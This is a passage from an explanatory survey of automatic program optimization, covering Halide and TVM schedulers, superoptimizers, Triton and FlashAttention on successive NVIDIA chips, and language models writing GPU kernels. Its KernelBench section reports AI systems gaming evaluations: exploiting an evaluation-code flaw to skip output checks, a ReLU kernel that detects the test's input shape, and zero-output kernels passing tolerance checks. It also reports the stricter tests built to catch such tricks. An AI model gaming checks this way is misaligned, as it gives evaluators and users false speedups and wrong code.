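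*Learning to Optimize Halide with Tree Search and Random Programs* (Adams, Ma and colleagues, 2019) widened the search space by letting the scheduler put tiles inside tiles and choose where to store a stage's results separately from where to compute them. The scheduler works from a program's last stage back to its first, keeping the 32 most promising partial schedules at each step. The cost model that ranks them includes a small neural network trained on timings of randomly generated programs.

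They tested several versions of the scheduler on 16 applications. The speeds below are averages relative to the 2016 scheduler.

| Schedule from | Speed |
|---|---|
| 2016 scheduler | 1.00 |
| New search, old choices | 1.28 |
| New search, wider choices | 1.75 |
| The same, with 32 schedules timed (about ten minutes) | 1.95 |
| The same, with three hours of timing and retraining | 2.35 |
| Human experts | 1.70 |

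The better search and cost model made programs 28% faster within the old space, so the 2016 scheduler had missed some of the gains available there. Widening the space added another 37%. Ten minutes of timing also added 11% and three hours added a further 21%, so there were still gains to find after ten minutes.

Adams and colleagues say their automatic scheduler was the first to beat human experts by a significant margin on average. That is true only of the versions that measure how long schedules take to run, since the version without timing was just 3% ahead. One poor schedule also lowered the experts' average speed. Without it, their average rises to 2.10, which is still below what the scheduler achieves with hours of timing. Adams and colleagues say the core of the scheduler is now part of Halide.

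Graphics processors add levels to the problem because a schedule must divide the work among blocks of threads, the threads in each block and the steps within each thread. A chain of 14 simple image filters can have almost three million options. The best earlier scheduler for these chips, by Savvas Sioutas and colleagues, allowed only one level of tiles and could not produce the unrolled inner block that fast matrix multiplication needs.

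Anderson, Adams and colleagues (2021) included both in *Efficient Automatic Scheduling of Imaging and Vision Pipelines for the GPU*. To keep the search manageable, their scheduler groups similar schedules and evaluates only a few from each group. It also decides early how to schedule the stages that need the least computation, then searches mostly over the rest. With these shortcuts, it evaluated about 5% as many schedules as without them, and the schedules it chose were about 20% faster, probably because the shortcuts made it try more varied structures.

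On 17 applications, with about 20 minutes of timing for each, the new scheduler's programs were on average 66% faster than those from the scheduler by Sioutas and colleagues, and 0.95 times as fast as the best human schedules. This was a hard test, because the experts had seen the automatic results and were trying to beat them. One expert spent days on a single application after the scheduler had finished. The scheduler's programs were still faster than the experts' on most of the applications.

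Where the experts won, they often used techniques that the scheduler could not, such as letting threads add to the same memory location without interfering with each other, or passing data directly from one thread to another. Anderson and colleagues did not measure how much each technique contributed. But as with the Pentium 4, much of the experts' remaining advantage seems to have come from techniques outside the search space.

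### TVM, AutoTVM and Ansor

Compilers for neural networks developed similarly. *TVM* (Chen, Moreau and colleagues, 2018) adopted Halide's separation of algorithm from schedule and added scheduling steps for graphics processors and AI chips. One of these steps replaces a group of loops with a chip's own matrix instruction. Developers describe the instruction in the same language they use for algorithms, so they can support a new chip without rewriting the schedule language.

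TVM also made it easier to fuse operations. Most neural-network software calls a separate library kernel for each operation, and each kernel writes its result to memory for the next one to read. A fused kernel performs several operations without those transfers. In tests by Chen and colleagues, fusion alone made programs 1.2 to 2 times as fast. Library writers cannot provide every useful combination, because they would need a version for each data layout, number format and chip. On whole networks, TVM was 1.2 to 3.8 times as fast as existing software that relied on hand-tuned libraries.

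TVM's first automatic tuner, AutoTVM, works from templates. For each operation, an expert writes the program's structure and leaves gaps for numbers such as tile sizes, and the tuner looks for the best values. A template therefore works well only if the expert chose the right structure. *Ansor* (Zheng, Jia and colleagues, 2020) reports that TVM then contained more than 15,000 lines of templates.

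Ansor, a later tuner for TVM, generates the structures itself:

1. It starts from the mathematical definition of the computation and applies a few general rules in every valid combination. One rule adds several levels of tiles, another fuses an operation with the next one, and another splits a long sum so that several cores can share it. Each result is a sketch, an outline of a program without specific sizes.
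2. It picks sketches at random and fills in tile sizes and other details to make complete programs.
3. It alters these programs and combines parts of different ones, using a cost model to score thousands of candidates within seconds.
4. It compiles and times the most promising programs, retrains the cost model on the results and starts the next round.

Zheng and colleagues tested Ansor on ten common operations with an Intel processor. It matched or beat every other search tool on all ten, with speedups of 1.1 to 22.5 times. Some of the largest gains came from structures that the other tools lacked. For example, computing the norm of a matrix requires adding up the squares of all its entries, and only Ansor could divide that sum among the cores. In the best cases, Ansor made whole networks run 3.8 times as fast as the best alternative on the Intel processor, 2.6 times as fast on an ARM processor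 and 1.7 times as fast on an NVIDIA chip. But AutoTVM did very well on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network for which experts had written excellent templates.

Zheng and colleagues also restricted Ansor to a space similar to that of the hand-written templates. On MobileNet-V2, another image network, this version ended up with slower code than one that sampled the full space at random without improving its samples. In that test, a wider space helped more than a better search method.

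Ansor's rules also have limits. When Anderson and colleagues tried Ansor on a chain of image filters, it produced a schedule 2.5 times slower than the best known one. Ansor first splits a large program into parts and schedules each part separately. That works for most neural networks, but here Ansor put every filter in its own part, so it could not fuse them.

### How much a longer search still finds

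Zheng and colleagues state that Ansor typically converges within about 1,000 trials per kernel, where each trial compiles and times one version. Ansor is also designed for diminishing returns. When it tunes a whole network, it moves on from any kernel that has stopped improving and spends the time on others.

More recent measurements go up to 10,240 trials. In *Toward Compiler World Models*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Ansor's search a new cost model, which predicts the effect of a schedule one step at a time. On an NVIDIA RTX 4090, they tuned 22 representative pieces of neural networks with 1,024 trials each and compared the resulting kernels with those from the original Ansor at several budgets. Their own kernels stayed the same, so changes in the ratio show how much Ansor gained from extra trials. Ansor's kernels took 1.09 times as long as theirs after 1,024 trials and 1.05 times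 as long after 2,048. Doubling the trials made Ansor's kernels 1.09 / 1.05 = 1.04 times as fast.

| Ansor's trials | Ansor's time ÷ time with the new cost model | Ansor's speed (1,024 trials = 1) | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | | 0.69 | |
| 1,024 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 2,048 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 4,096 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 4% |
| 8,192 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 3% |
| 10,240 | 0.98 | 1.11 | unclear |

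The first row comes from a separate comparison, in which the baseline is the kernels that the new cost model found in 64 trials. Ansor's kernels took 1.37 times as long to run as the baseline after 64 trials and 0.95 times as long after 1,024, so the extra trials made Ansor's kernels 1.37 / 0.95 = 1.44 times as fast.

Returns diminish with more trials. The search gained 44% from the 960 trials after the first 64, but only 11% from the next 7,168. Even so, it kept finding faster kernels well beyond the 1,000 trials that Zheng and colleagues considered enough.

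The last two rows are too close together to prove a plateau, though they look like one. Going from 8,192 to 10,240 trials adds only a quarter, or about a third of a doubling. If every doubling still brought 3%, this step would bring about 1%. Rounding the ratios to two decimals could hide most of that, and random variation between runs could easily hide the rest. A run with 32,768 trials would be a better test, because the kernels would be about 6% faster than at 8,192 trials if growth were steady and no faster if it had stopped.

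Whether the search runs out would make little difference to most users. Doubling the number of trials ten more times, with a 3% gain each time, would make the kernels about a third faster but would require 8.4 million trials. At one second per trial, that would take 97 days for a single kernel.

The average also combines kernels for which the search has finished with others for which it has not. After 16 trials on a matrix multiplication from the language model GPT-Neo, Ansor's version took 15 times as long to run as the version found with the new cost model. The two were within 1% of each other after 64 trials and equally fast after 1,024. When two differently guided searches reach the same speed, both have probably found the best version in the space, or one very close to it. For a piece of another language model, BERT, Ansor's kernel still took 31% longer after 1,024 trials, so Ansor had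 not exhausted the space.

The new cost model mainly seems to help the search find good kernels sooner. Its average lead over Ansor shrank from 33% after 200 seconds of tuning to 7% after 3,000 seconds. With 1,024 trials, it came within 2.2% of Ansor's result with 10,240. Pan and colleagues didn't test the new model with 10,240 trials, so it might have improved further. They accept that it cannot help if the search never generates a good schedule.

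### Superoptimizers

For very short pieces of code, an exhaustive search can prove that no better version exists. In 1987 the computer scientist Alexia Massalin wrote the first superoptimizer, which tried every sequence of machine instructions, shortest first, until one computed the required function. Because it had already ruled out all shorter sequences, the first one that worked was the shortest possible. The method quickly becomes impractical as code gets longer. With 50 instructions to choose from at each position and a million tests per second, checking all sequences of five instructions takes about five minutes, but checking all sequences of ten takes about 3,000 years.

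STOKE, which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2013, handles longer sequences by making random changes. It usually keeps those that improve the code and occasionally accepts a worse version to escape a dead end. On a multiplication routine used in encryption, it produced code 1.6 times as fast as GCC's at -O3 by replacing several narrow multiplications with a single wide one. An older tool could therefore find a method that nobody had listed as an option, at least for short code. Unlike Massalin's program, STOKE cannot show that its result is the best possible.

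Souper, which John Regehr helped to develop, searches for better versions of short instruction sequences in LLVM's intermediate code and uses a logic solver to prove that each replacement is correct. Its replacements made the Clang compiler's own executable 4.4% smaller. LLVM's developers can add such replacements to the compiler as permanent rules, so programs compiled later benefit without a new search.

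## Do new chips and new workloads renew the gains? The case of Triton

ATLAS's developers argued that automatic tuning yields new gains whenever the hardware changes. NVIDIA's recent graphics processors are a hard test of that argument, because each generation has changed how a fast kernel must work as well as how large its tiles should be. Triton, a popular language for writing kernels for these chips, includes an autotuner but leaves much more of the design to the programmer than Ansor does.

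### How Triton works

A graphics processor runs thousands of threads at once. In CUDA, NVIDIA's usual language for these chips, the programmer writes what a single thread does. That means deciding which numbers each thread loads, which of them go into the small, fast memory that a group of threads shares, and when threads must wait for each other. Tillet, Kung and Cox (2019), in *Triton*, proposed a language in which the programmer describes operations on whole blocks of data. Matrix multiplication looks roughly like this:

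```
tunable TM, TN = 16, 32, 64 or 128
tunable TK = 8 or 16

kernel matmul(A, B, C, K)
  rows = the TM rows of C that this copy computes
  cols = the TN columns of C that this copy computes
  sum  = a TM-by-TN block of zeros
  for k = 0 to K-1 in steps of TK
    a = load A[rows, k to k+TK-1]
    b = load B[k to k+TK-1, cols]
    sum = sum + dot(a, b)
  store sum in C[rows, cols]
```

Many copies of the program run at the same time, one for each block of C. The code doesn't mention threads, so the compiler has to do the rest:

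- It divides each block among the threads.
- It arranges the threads so that neighbours read neighbouring addresses, which the memory can deliver in one transfer.
- It decides which blocks to keep in shared memory and when to reuse the space.
- It makes threads wait where one might otherwise read data that another has not yet written.
- It starts loading the next blocks while the program multiplies the current ones.

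Triton's autotuner has few choices left to make. In the 2019 experiments, it tried every power of two from 32 to 128 for the size of the blocks, from 8 to 32 for the pieces inside them, and from 1 to 4 for the smallest pieces, which makes at most 27 combinations per dimension.

Tillet and colleagues tested Triton on an NVIDIA GTX 1070. Triton's matrix multiplication was generally as fast as that of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear algebra library, and both exceeded 90% of the chip's peak rate on certain tasks. Other automatic tools were two to three times slower, although AutoTVM came within a factor of two when the matrix sizes were multiples of 32. cuBLAS was faster on some small matrices from language models because it could split long sums into independent parts, which the Triton kernel did not do.

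Triton also beat one of the convolution methods in cuDNN, NVIDIA's neural network library, on layers from ResNet. Tillet and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA had put little work into that method because cuDNN has a better one for those layers. No library offered a fused kernel for shift convolutions, a new kind of layer. Tillet and colleagues wrote one in Triton, in which the shifting added almost no time.

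The GTX 1070 was three years old and lacked tensor cores, the matrix units that NVIDIA had been building into other chips since 2017. Tillet and colleagues left support for tensor cores to future work.

### Why Triton spread

OpenAI released Triton for general use in 2021. At first it ran only on recent NVIDIA chips, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases Triton, a programming language for AI workload optimization*. Since version 2.0 in 2023, PyTorch has had a compiler that generates Triton code for graphics processors, which means many people use Triton without writing it themselves. Guan, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TLX* that PyTorch's library of ready-made operations also includes Triton kernels. By contrast, Adams describes TVM's schedule language as now almost an internal detail of a larger system.

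Tuning time is probably one reason. At one second per trial, Ansor's roughly 1,000 trials take about 17 minutes per kernel. That is too long for a compiler that has to produce dozens of new kernels whenever a user changes a network. Trying a few block sizes takes far less time.

Triton also lets programmers write algorithms that a search over schedules cannot find. FlashAttention, for example, rescales partial results as it goes, so reordering the steps of ordinary attention will not produce it, but a programmer can write it directly in Triton. However, TVM needs only one line to define a matrix multiplication, and Tillet and colleagues acknowledge that Triton takes more programming effort.

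### FlashAttention on three generations of chips

Attention is the best-documented case of what happens to a tuned kernel when the chip changes. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports up to 230 trillion operations per second on an A100, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2020, or 73% of the chip's peak. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same kernel reached only 35% of the peak on the A100's successor, the H100, where good matrix multiplication kernels reached 80 to 90%. The kernel ran about 1.5 times as fast on the H100 as on the A100, but the peak had tripled.

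| Kernel | Chip | Trillion operations per second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | about 350 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |

These are peak results with 16-bit numbers, so typical speeds are lower.

FlashAttention-2 was less efficient on the H100 partly because it used the older chip's matrix instructions and partly because it left the tensor cores idle. Attention alternates between multiplying matrices and computing exponentials. The H100 can do 989 trillion matrix operations per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. With 128 numbers per item, there are 512 matrix operations for every exponential, so the exponentials take about half as long as the multiplications. If the chip does the two in turn, the tensor cores are idle a third of the time.

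The H100's Hopper design offered a way around this. Its tensor cores can run while the threads that started them do other work, and a separate unit copies data without occupying the threads. Shah and colleagues assigned some threads to load data and others to compute. They also made two groups of computing threads take turns, so that one group calculates exponentials while the other uses the tensor cores. Within each group, the next multiplication starts before the current exponentials are finished.

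In one test, the full FlashAttention-3 kernel ran at 661 trillion operations per second. It ran at 582 without the overlap inside each group and at 570 without separate loading threads. Both are still far above FlashAttention-2's speed, so much of the improvement probably came simply from using Hopper's new instructions. Hopper also supports 8-bit numbers, and FlashAttention-3 reached nearly 1,200 trillion operations per second with them.

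The next design, Blackwell, moved the bottleneck again. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculate that one of its processing units needs 1,024 cycles for the matrix operations on a block of 128 × 128 scores, half as many as on Hopper. The exponentials also take 1,024 cycles, the same as before, because NVIDIA doubled the speed of the tensor cores but not of the exponential unit. Blackwell also does not run Hopper's matrix instructions, so kernels that used them could not be reused unchanged.

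Zadouri and colleagues remedied this by calculating 10 to 25% of the exponentials with ordinary multiplications and additions, using a polynomial accurate enough for 16-bit results. Moving a quarter of them cuts the exponential unit's work from 1,024 cycles to 768. The new kernel also skips most of FlashAttention's rescaling steps, rescaling only when a row's maximum has risen so far that the correction would exceed a factor of 256. Blackwell's new memory for tensor-core results also helps by freeing registers and allowing larger tiles.

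### How much could a tool have found?

People devised all these changes. An autotuner could choose the fraction of exponentials to calculate by polynomial, which Zadouri and colleagues set by experiment, but somebody first had to think of using a polynomial. Experts were therefore responsible for the rise from 35% to 75% on the H100 and for nearly all of FlashAttention-4's gains on Blackwell.

A later tool shows that part of this work can be automated. Soi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Software Pipelining and Warp Specialization for Tensor Core GPUs*, built a system called Twill, which treats the timing of a kernel's steps as a puzzle for a constraint solver. In their simplified example, each pass through the attention loop has three steps:

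1. Multiply to get a block of scores (tensor cores, one time unit).
2. Take exponentials (exponential unit, one time unit).
3. Multiply by the values and add to the output (tensor cores, one time unit).

If the steps run in order, each pass takes three units. But the tensor cores are busy for only two of them, so a schedule that overlaps neighbouring passes might finish one every two units, but no faster. Twill starts with the shortest conceivable interval and uses the solver to look for a schedule that respects the order of the steps, the available registers and memory, and the delays when groups of threads exchange data. If none exists, Twill tries a longer interval. The first schedule it finds is the best possible if its description of the chip is right.

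Starting from a plain description of attention, Twill produced the schedules of FlashAttention-3 on Hopper and FlashAttention-4 on Blackwell in tens of seconds to a few minutes. Kernels built on its schedules came within 1% of hand-tuned ones. By comparison, Soi and colleagues say that a year passed between Hopper's release and FlashAttention-3, though more than two years passed between NVIDIA's announcement of Hopper in 2022 and the FlashAttention-3 paper in July 2024.

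Twill automates only one layer of the experts' work, though an important one, so it would not necessarily have saved the whole delay. Its developers already knew the answers, and they had to describe each chip's costs and restrictions by hand. Twill handles only simple loops and does not choose tile sizes. It also only arranges the steps it is given, so it would not have replaced exponentials with polynomials.

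### Triton's record on the new chips

Triton's attention kernels were slower than hand-written ones by a similar margin on the A100 and H100, and by a much larger margin on the B200. The table compares speeds in the forward pass, which computes the output. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the network.

| Chip | Hand-written kernel | Its speed ÷ Triton kernel's |
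|---|---|---|
| A100 | FlashAttention-2 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| H100 | FlashAttention-3 | up to 1.5 |
| B200 | FlashAttention-4 | 2.1 to 2.7 |

The comparison is not quite fair to Triton. On the A100 and H100, the Triton kernels used an older version of FlashAttention, so some of the gap comes from the algorithm, not the language. The figures also come from the developers of the hand-written kernels.

Twill provides a cleaner test because the schedule was already settled. Soi and colleagues had planned to use Triton to compile Twill's schedules into machine code for the H100 and B200. Triton either failed to compile them or produced slow kernels, because it handled memory, data layout and synchronization poorly, so the researchers translated the schedules into CUDA by hand. In late 2025, Triton's compiler could not make good use of either chip for attention even when it was given the schedule.

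The best results for Triton on Blackwell come from TLX, an extension that gives programmers more control by adding commands for assigning different jobs to different threads. Guan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built it. On NVIDIA's GB200, TLX matrix multiplications of about 200 lines performed similarly to PyTorch's best kernels. For attention on the B200, TLX was close to the best implementations in most settings but clearly slower on short texts with causal attention, in which later items cannot affect earlier ones.

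A few months later, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) used TLX to beat FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average over 24 cases. The non-causal forward pass gained 13.0%, while the causal one was 1.5% slower. The kernel avoids rescaling in the non-causal case by fixing in advance the number it subtracts from each score, and it uses a cruder approximation for the exponentials. These changes reduce accuracy. The largest relative error in one of the training gradients was 1.5%, against 0.24% for FlashAttention-4.

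A kernel written in an extended Triton went from less than half the speed of the best hand-written code to slightly above it once people could specify by hand what the compiler had failed to determine. Stashuk and colleagues don't credit the language for this gain. They say the same ideas would work elsewhere and plan to add them to FlashAttention-4.

### Why newer languages hand control back

Triton's compiler normally has all the threads working on a block run the same program. That suited older chips, but the best kernels for Hopper and Blackwell have some threads loading data, others starting multiplications and others computing exponentials. Newer chips also require more threads to cooperate on a single matrix instruction. It involved 8 threads on NVIDIA's 2017 design, 32 on the A100 and 128 on Hopper, and on Blackwell it can span two whole groups of threads.

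A compiler that hides all this from the programmer needs a new way to divide the work for each new chip design. Guan and colleagues call the resulting delay "compiler catch-up" and argue that compilers cannot infer many of these decisions in a reasonable compilation time. Triton's developers responded with Gluon, a lower-level language in which programmers control data layout and the roles of threads. TileLang keeps the block style but also exposes more of the kernel's structure.

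NVIDIA's CuTe DSL gives programmers the building blocks of the company's C++ kernel library in Python, and lets them use individual chip instructions when necessary. Zadouri and colleagues chose it for FlashAttention-4. Kernels compile 20 to 30 times faster than with the C++ version, so experts can try more ideas in a day, but they still do the tuning by hand.

These languages carry a risk that Adams had identified. In his account, makers of new hardware usually fail either by offering a portable language and a clever compiler that does well on benchmarks but poorly on real code, or by offering a low-level language that nobody wants to write. TLX is meant to limit the second risk by keeping ordinary Triton for the parts of a kernel that don't need special treatment.

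### Five years for a compiler, two for a chip

Adams estimates that an optimizing compiler for new hardware takes about five years of work before it does well on code its developers haven't seen. Until then, a compiler engineer has to help with each new program. He gave the figure on a slide, without data, and it supports the case for the kind of language he works on, so it is best read as an experienced practitioner's guess.

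If he is right, two-year chip cycles are a serious problem. NVIDIA introduced Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. A compiler written from scratch for Hopper would be good in 2027, and one for Blackwell in 2029, each after the next generation had arrived. Most of a compiler carries over between generations, but to finish within two years, at least 60% of the work would have to carry over each time. Changes that only enlarge a cache or add cores probably meet that condition, but Triton's trouble with Twill's schedules suggests that Hopper's background tensor cores and Blackwell's separate memory for tensor-core results did not.

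Experts also have trouble keeping up. FlashAttention-3 appeared in the year that NVIDIA introduced Blackwell, the kind of delay that ATLAS's developers had complained about. The delay was shorter for FlashAttention-4. Zadouri and colleagues published the paper in March 2026, but according to their post *FlashAttention-4*, they had first released the code eight months earlier. They also helped NVIDIA add some of the techniques to cuDNN. FlashAttention-4 had been up to 1.3 times as fast as an earlier version of cuDNN, and the newer version is about as fast as FlashAttention-4. Once experts have found a method, vendor libraries can spread it to all their users without any search.

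### What renews itself

New chips reopen the gap between existing kernels and the hardware limit, and it can then close almost completely. Stashuk and colleagues measured a non-causal forward kernel on the B200 that kept the tensor cores busy for about 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles. At the same clock speed, further tuning could make that kernel at most 3.7% faster unless it also reduced the matrix work.

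Even a change within one generation can reopen the gap. *MpFA* (2026) explains that attention kernels for the consumer version of Blackwell cannot make full use of the data-centre version, which moves data to its tensor cores differently. New number formats have a similar effect. Blackwell is faster with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, but each group of values needs a shared scaling factor. In training, each matrix in attention is used in two products that need the groups to run in different directions. *FLAMIA* (2026) describes a new way to group values, by 32 consecutive items, that avoids storing two 8-bit versions of each matrix.

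New hardware can also reduce the value of an existing optimization. NVIDIA doubled the speed of the exponential unit in the B300 and GB300, which leaves less to gain from approximating exponentials in software. Stashuk and colleagues' forward kernels had a 13% lead over FlashAttention-4 on the B200. On the GB300, in tests with somewhat different settings, the two were within about 1% of each other, with or without causal attention.

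An autotuner can close the gap again on a new chip only when the chip needs different values for the old settings. Triton can choose new block sizes for any chip in minutes, and ATLAS's argument from changing hardware still holds for that kind of change. On Hopper and Blackwell, most of the gain in attention came from new instructions, thread roles and arithmetic, which people had to add before any tool could tune them. Twill suggests that solvers can take over the scheduling once somebody has described the chip.

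New workloads favour automatic tools more than new chips do. With the shift convolution, the chip was familiar and no expert had yet written a fused kernel, so a fairly simple Triton program was enough. The same is true of most kernels that PyTorch's compiler generates, because they are combinations of operations that nobody would think worth tuning by hand. Attention on a new chip is the opposite case, because it is valuable enough to attract the best kernel programmers and depends on the features that the compiler does not yet support.

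## Do language models beat well-tuned code?

The best language models now write correct kernels for nearly all common test problems, and about half of those kernels beat PyTorch's standard code. Kernels tuned by experts or autotuners are much harder to beat. Published speedups range from below 1x to several hundred x, largely because researchers chose different baselines and some checked outputs more carefully than others.

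### What KernelBench measures

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that most later work uses. In each of its 250 tasks, a language model must make a PyTorch program run faster without changing its output. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a good kernel can fuse, and Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. The model chooses which parts to replace and which programming language to use.

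To check a kernel, KernelBench runs it and the original program on five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs, with some allowance for rounding. It then times both programs. The main score is

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as the baseline) / (all tasks).

Suppose a model writes correct kernels for eight of ten tasks. If five of the eight are faster than the baseline, including two that are more than twice as fast, fast_0 is 80%, fast_1 is 50% and fast_2 is 20%.

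KernelBench has two baselines. The first is PyTorch's default eager mode, in which each operation calls a ready-made kernel, and most matrix multiplications and convolutions go to cuBLAS and cuDNN. The second is torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations. Eager mode is hard to beat on a single large multiplication but easier to beat on a sequence of simple steps, because it does not fuse them.

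The models of early 2025 did poorly. With one attempt per task, DeepSeek R1 beat eager mode on 12% of Level 1, 36% of Level 2 and 2% of Level 3. OpenAI's o1 did so on 10%, 24% and 12%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 10%, 7% and 2%. Giving R1 ten rounds with error messages and timings raised its scores to 43%, 72% and 18%.

A few kernels already used a better algorithm. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. A generated kernel scaled each row by the corresponding diagonal entry instead of multiplying by all the zeros. It ran 13 times as fast as PyTorch, a speedup that tuning the tile size of an ordinary multiplication could not have achieved.

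### How false speedups arise

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search, and reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Within days, outside programmers found that some of the kernels did not perform the required computation. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid a real check of their output. The company tightened its tests and began revising the paper. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the system's average speedup on KernelBench's Level 2 as only 1.36.

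Narrow test inputs cause similar errors. The ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, but KernelBench usually draws its inputs from between 0 and 1, so there are usually no negative numbers to replace. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU kernel that checks for the shape of the test input and returns the input unchanged. The kernel passed with a speedup of 374 times.

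Even the allowance for rounding can let a wrong kernel pass, as Agarwal, Garg and Singhal found in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026). One task computes softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. A row has 393,216 numbers, so the average share is about 0.0000025. With 16-bit numbers, the check accepts errors of up to 0.01, so a kernel that outputs only zeros passes. The same is true of three more of the 60 tasks that Agarwal and colleagues examined.

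Two generated softmax kernels benefited from this. One wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283-fold speedup, which aroused suspicion because no chip can move data that fast. The other scored a believable 1.7-fold speedup, and for two days Agarwal and colleagues took it for their best result. It had normalized each block of 1,024 numbers separately, so each row of 393,216 numbers added up to 384 instead of 1.

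A correct kernel can also look faster than it is if it is timed under conditions that differ from real use. Zeng and colleagues describe a convolution kernel that was clearly faster on its own but slowed down the network that used it. The kernel had a better way of reading its inputs from main memory, which helped in the isolated test. In the network, the previous layer had just left those inputs in cache, so the improvement no longer helped. Timing errors can also hide real gains. Agarwal and colleagues once withdrew a genuine result because their timing loop paused between runs and the chip's clock slowed down.

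The biggest distortion came from the baseline. Recent NVIDIA chips can multiply 32-bit matrices up to eight times as fast by using their tensor cores, which first round the numbers to a shorter format called TF32. PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices this way only if the user turns the option on, and KernelBench left it off. A generated kernel could therefore appear to beat PyTorch by a wide margin just by using the tensor cores.

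Several groups have since made the tests stricter. Sakana's researchers proposed a hardened benchmark, robust-kbench, and KernelBench's developers released a version with larger problems and more varied inputs. Zhang and colleagues turned on TF32 in the baseline and added hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. They kept the input shapes unchanged because GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel works correctly on any other shape, so a test with new shapes would have missed the trick.

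The TF32 baseline and the hidden tests together lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88. On Level 2, the TF32 baseline alone lowered it from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests took off only another 3%. The hidden tests mattered more on Level 1, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the TF32 baseline reduced it to 0.90. Zhang and colleagues then had two language models inspect the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Four turned out to be tricks, so the stricter tests catch most but not all of the cheating.

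### The scores of 2026

The table shows results from these stricter tests for five of the seven models Zhang and colleagues tried. Each model had five attempts per task without feedback, and the fastest correct kernel counted. The baseline is eager mode with TF32.

| Model | Correct | Correct and faster than PyTorch | Average speedup of correct kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 53.0% | 0.88 |
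| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 51.4% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 39.7% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 42.1% | 0.60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 40.9% | 0.47 |

GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 52% of Level 1 tasks, 65% of Level 2 and 32% of Level 3, against a harder baseline than the one the 2025 models failed to beat. Part of the improvement comes from having five attempts instead of one. Its average speedup is still below 1 because its kernels were often slower than PyTorch on tasks that consisted mainly of large multiplications.

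The choice of number format also lowers these averages. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the tensor cores anyway, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.63 times the speed of eager mode on Level 2. The 0.88 therefore does not show that models cannot beat PyTorch on average.

Agarwal and colleagues used a more demanding baseline, the fastest of several PyTorch timings, including eager mode and torch.compile. On 56 single operations with 16-bit numbers, GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91% and beat PyTorch on 22, or 39%. The median speedup among those 22 was 1.24. One win came from multiplying two upper-triangular matrices, whose product is zero below the diagonal. PyTorch computes the whole product and then clears the lower half, while the generated kernel computes only the upper half.

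The models in the table date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones are stronger. In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) gave several OpenAI models the same matrix multiplication and the same budget. GPT-5.5's kernel reached 87% of the speed of an autotuned Triton kernel, and GPT-6 Astra was the first to match it. The table therefore probably understates what the current Claude, GPT and Gemini models can do.

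### Why a mean speedup of 15 says little

Zeng and colleagues' system, LLM4LLM, lets a language model write and repair a kernel several times, then starts afresh with a short summary of what it has learned. On the 100 tasks of KernelBench's Level 2, it produced these speedups on an NVIDIA A100:

| Model and number of trials | Mean, against eager mode | Median, against eager mode | Median, against torch.compile | Tasks faster than torch.compile |
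|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 10 trials | 15.0 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4, 15 trials | 15.9 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15 trials | 28.0 | 1.68 | 1.43 | 77% |
| GLM-5, 15 trials | 22.2 | 1.68 | 1.43 | 76% |

With GPT-5.4 and ten trials, the mean speedup over eager mode is 15 but the median is 1.33, because a few of the speedups are very large. In the run with 15 trials, the 100 speedups add up to about 1,593. Half of them are at most 1.44 and the next quarter at most 4.69, so those 75 total at most about 189 (50 × 1.44 + 25 × 4.69). The other 25 must therefore average at least 56.

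Speedups that large are suspicious. Zhang and colleagues found three Level 2 tasks whose correct output is zero for every input, and excluded them from their own averages. A kernel can pass such a task without doing the computation. If the kernels for all three tasks did this and ran 400 times as fast as PyTorch, they would account for 1,200 of the 1,593. Zeng and colleagues relied on KernelBench's own checks to catch tricks, so this explanation is possible but unproven.

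TF32 probably inflated some of the more moderate gains as well. One task multiplies matrices and then normalizes, shifts, divides and transforms the result. PyTorch took 8.23 milliseconds. A kernel that fused only the later steps took 8.01 milliseconds, which suggests that the multiplication takes most of the time. A kernel that also did the multiplication took 1.42 milliseconds, a 5.8-fold gain over PyTorch. Fusion reduces memory traffic but doesn't speed up the multiplication itself, so most of this gain must come from something else, most likely TF32, which Triton uses by default for 32-bit multiplications.

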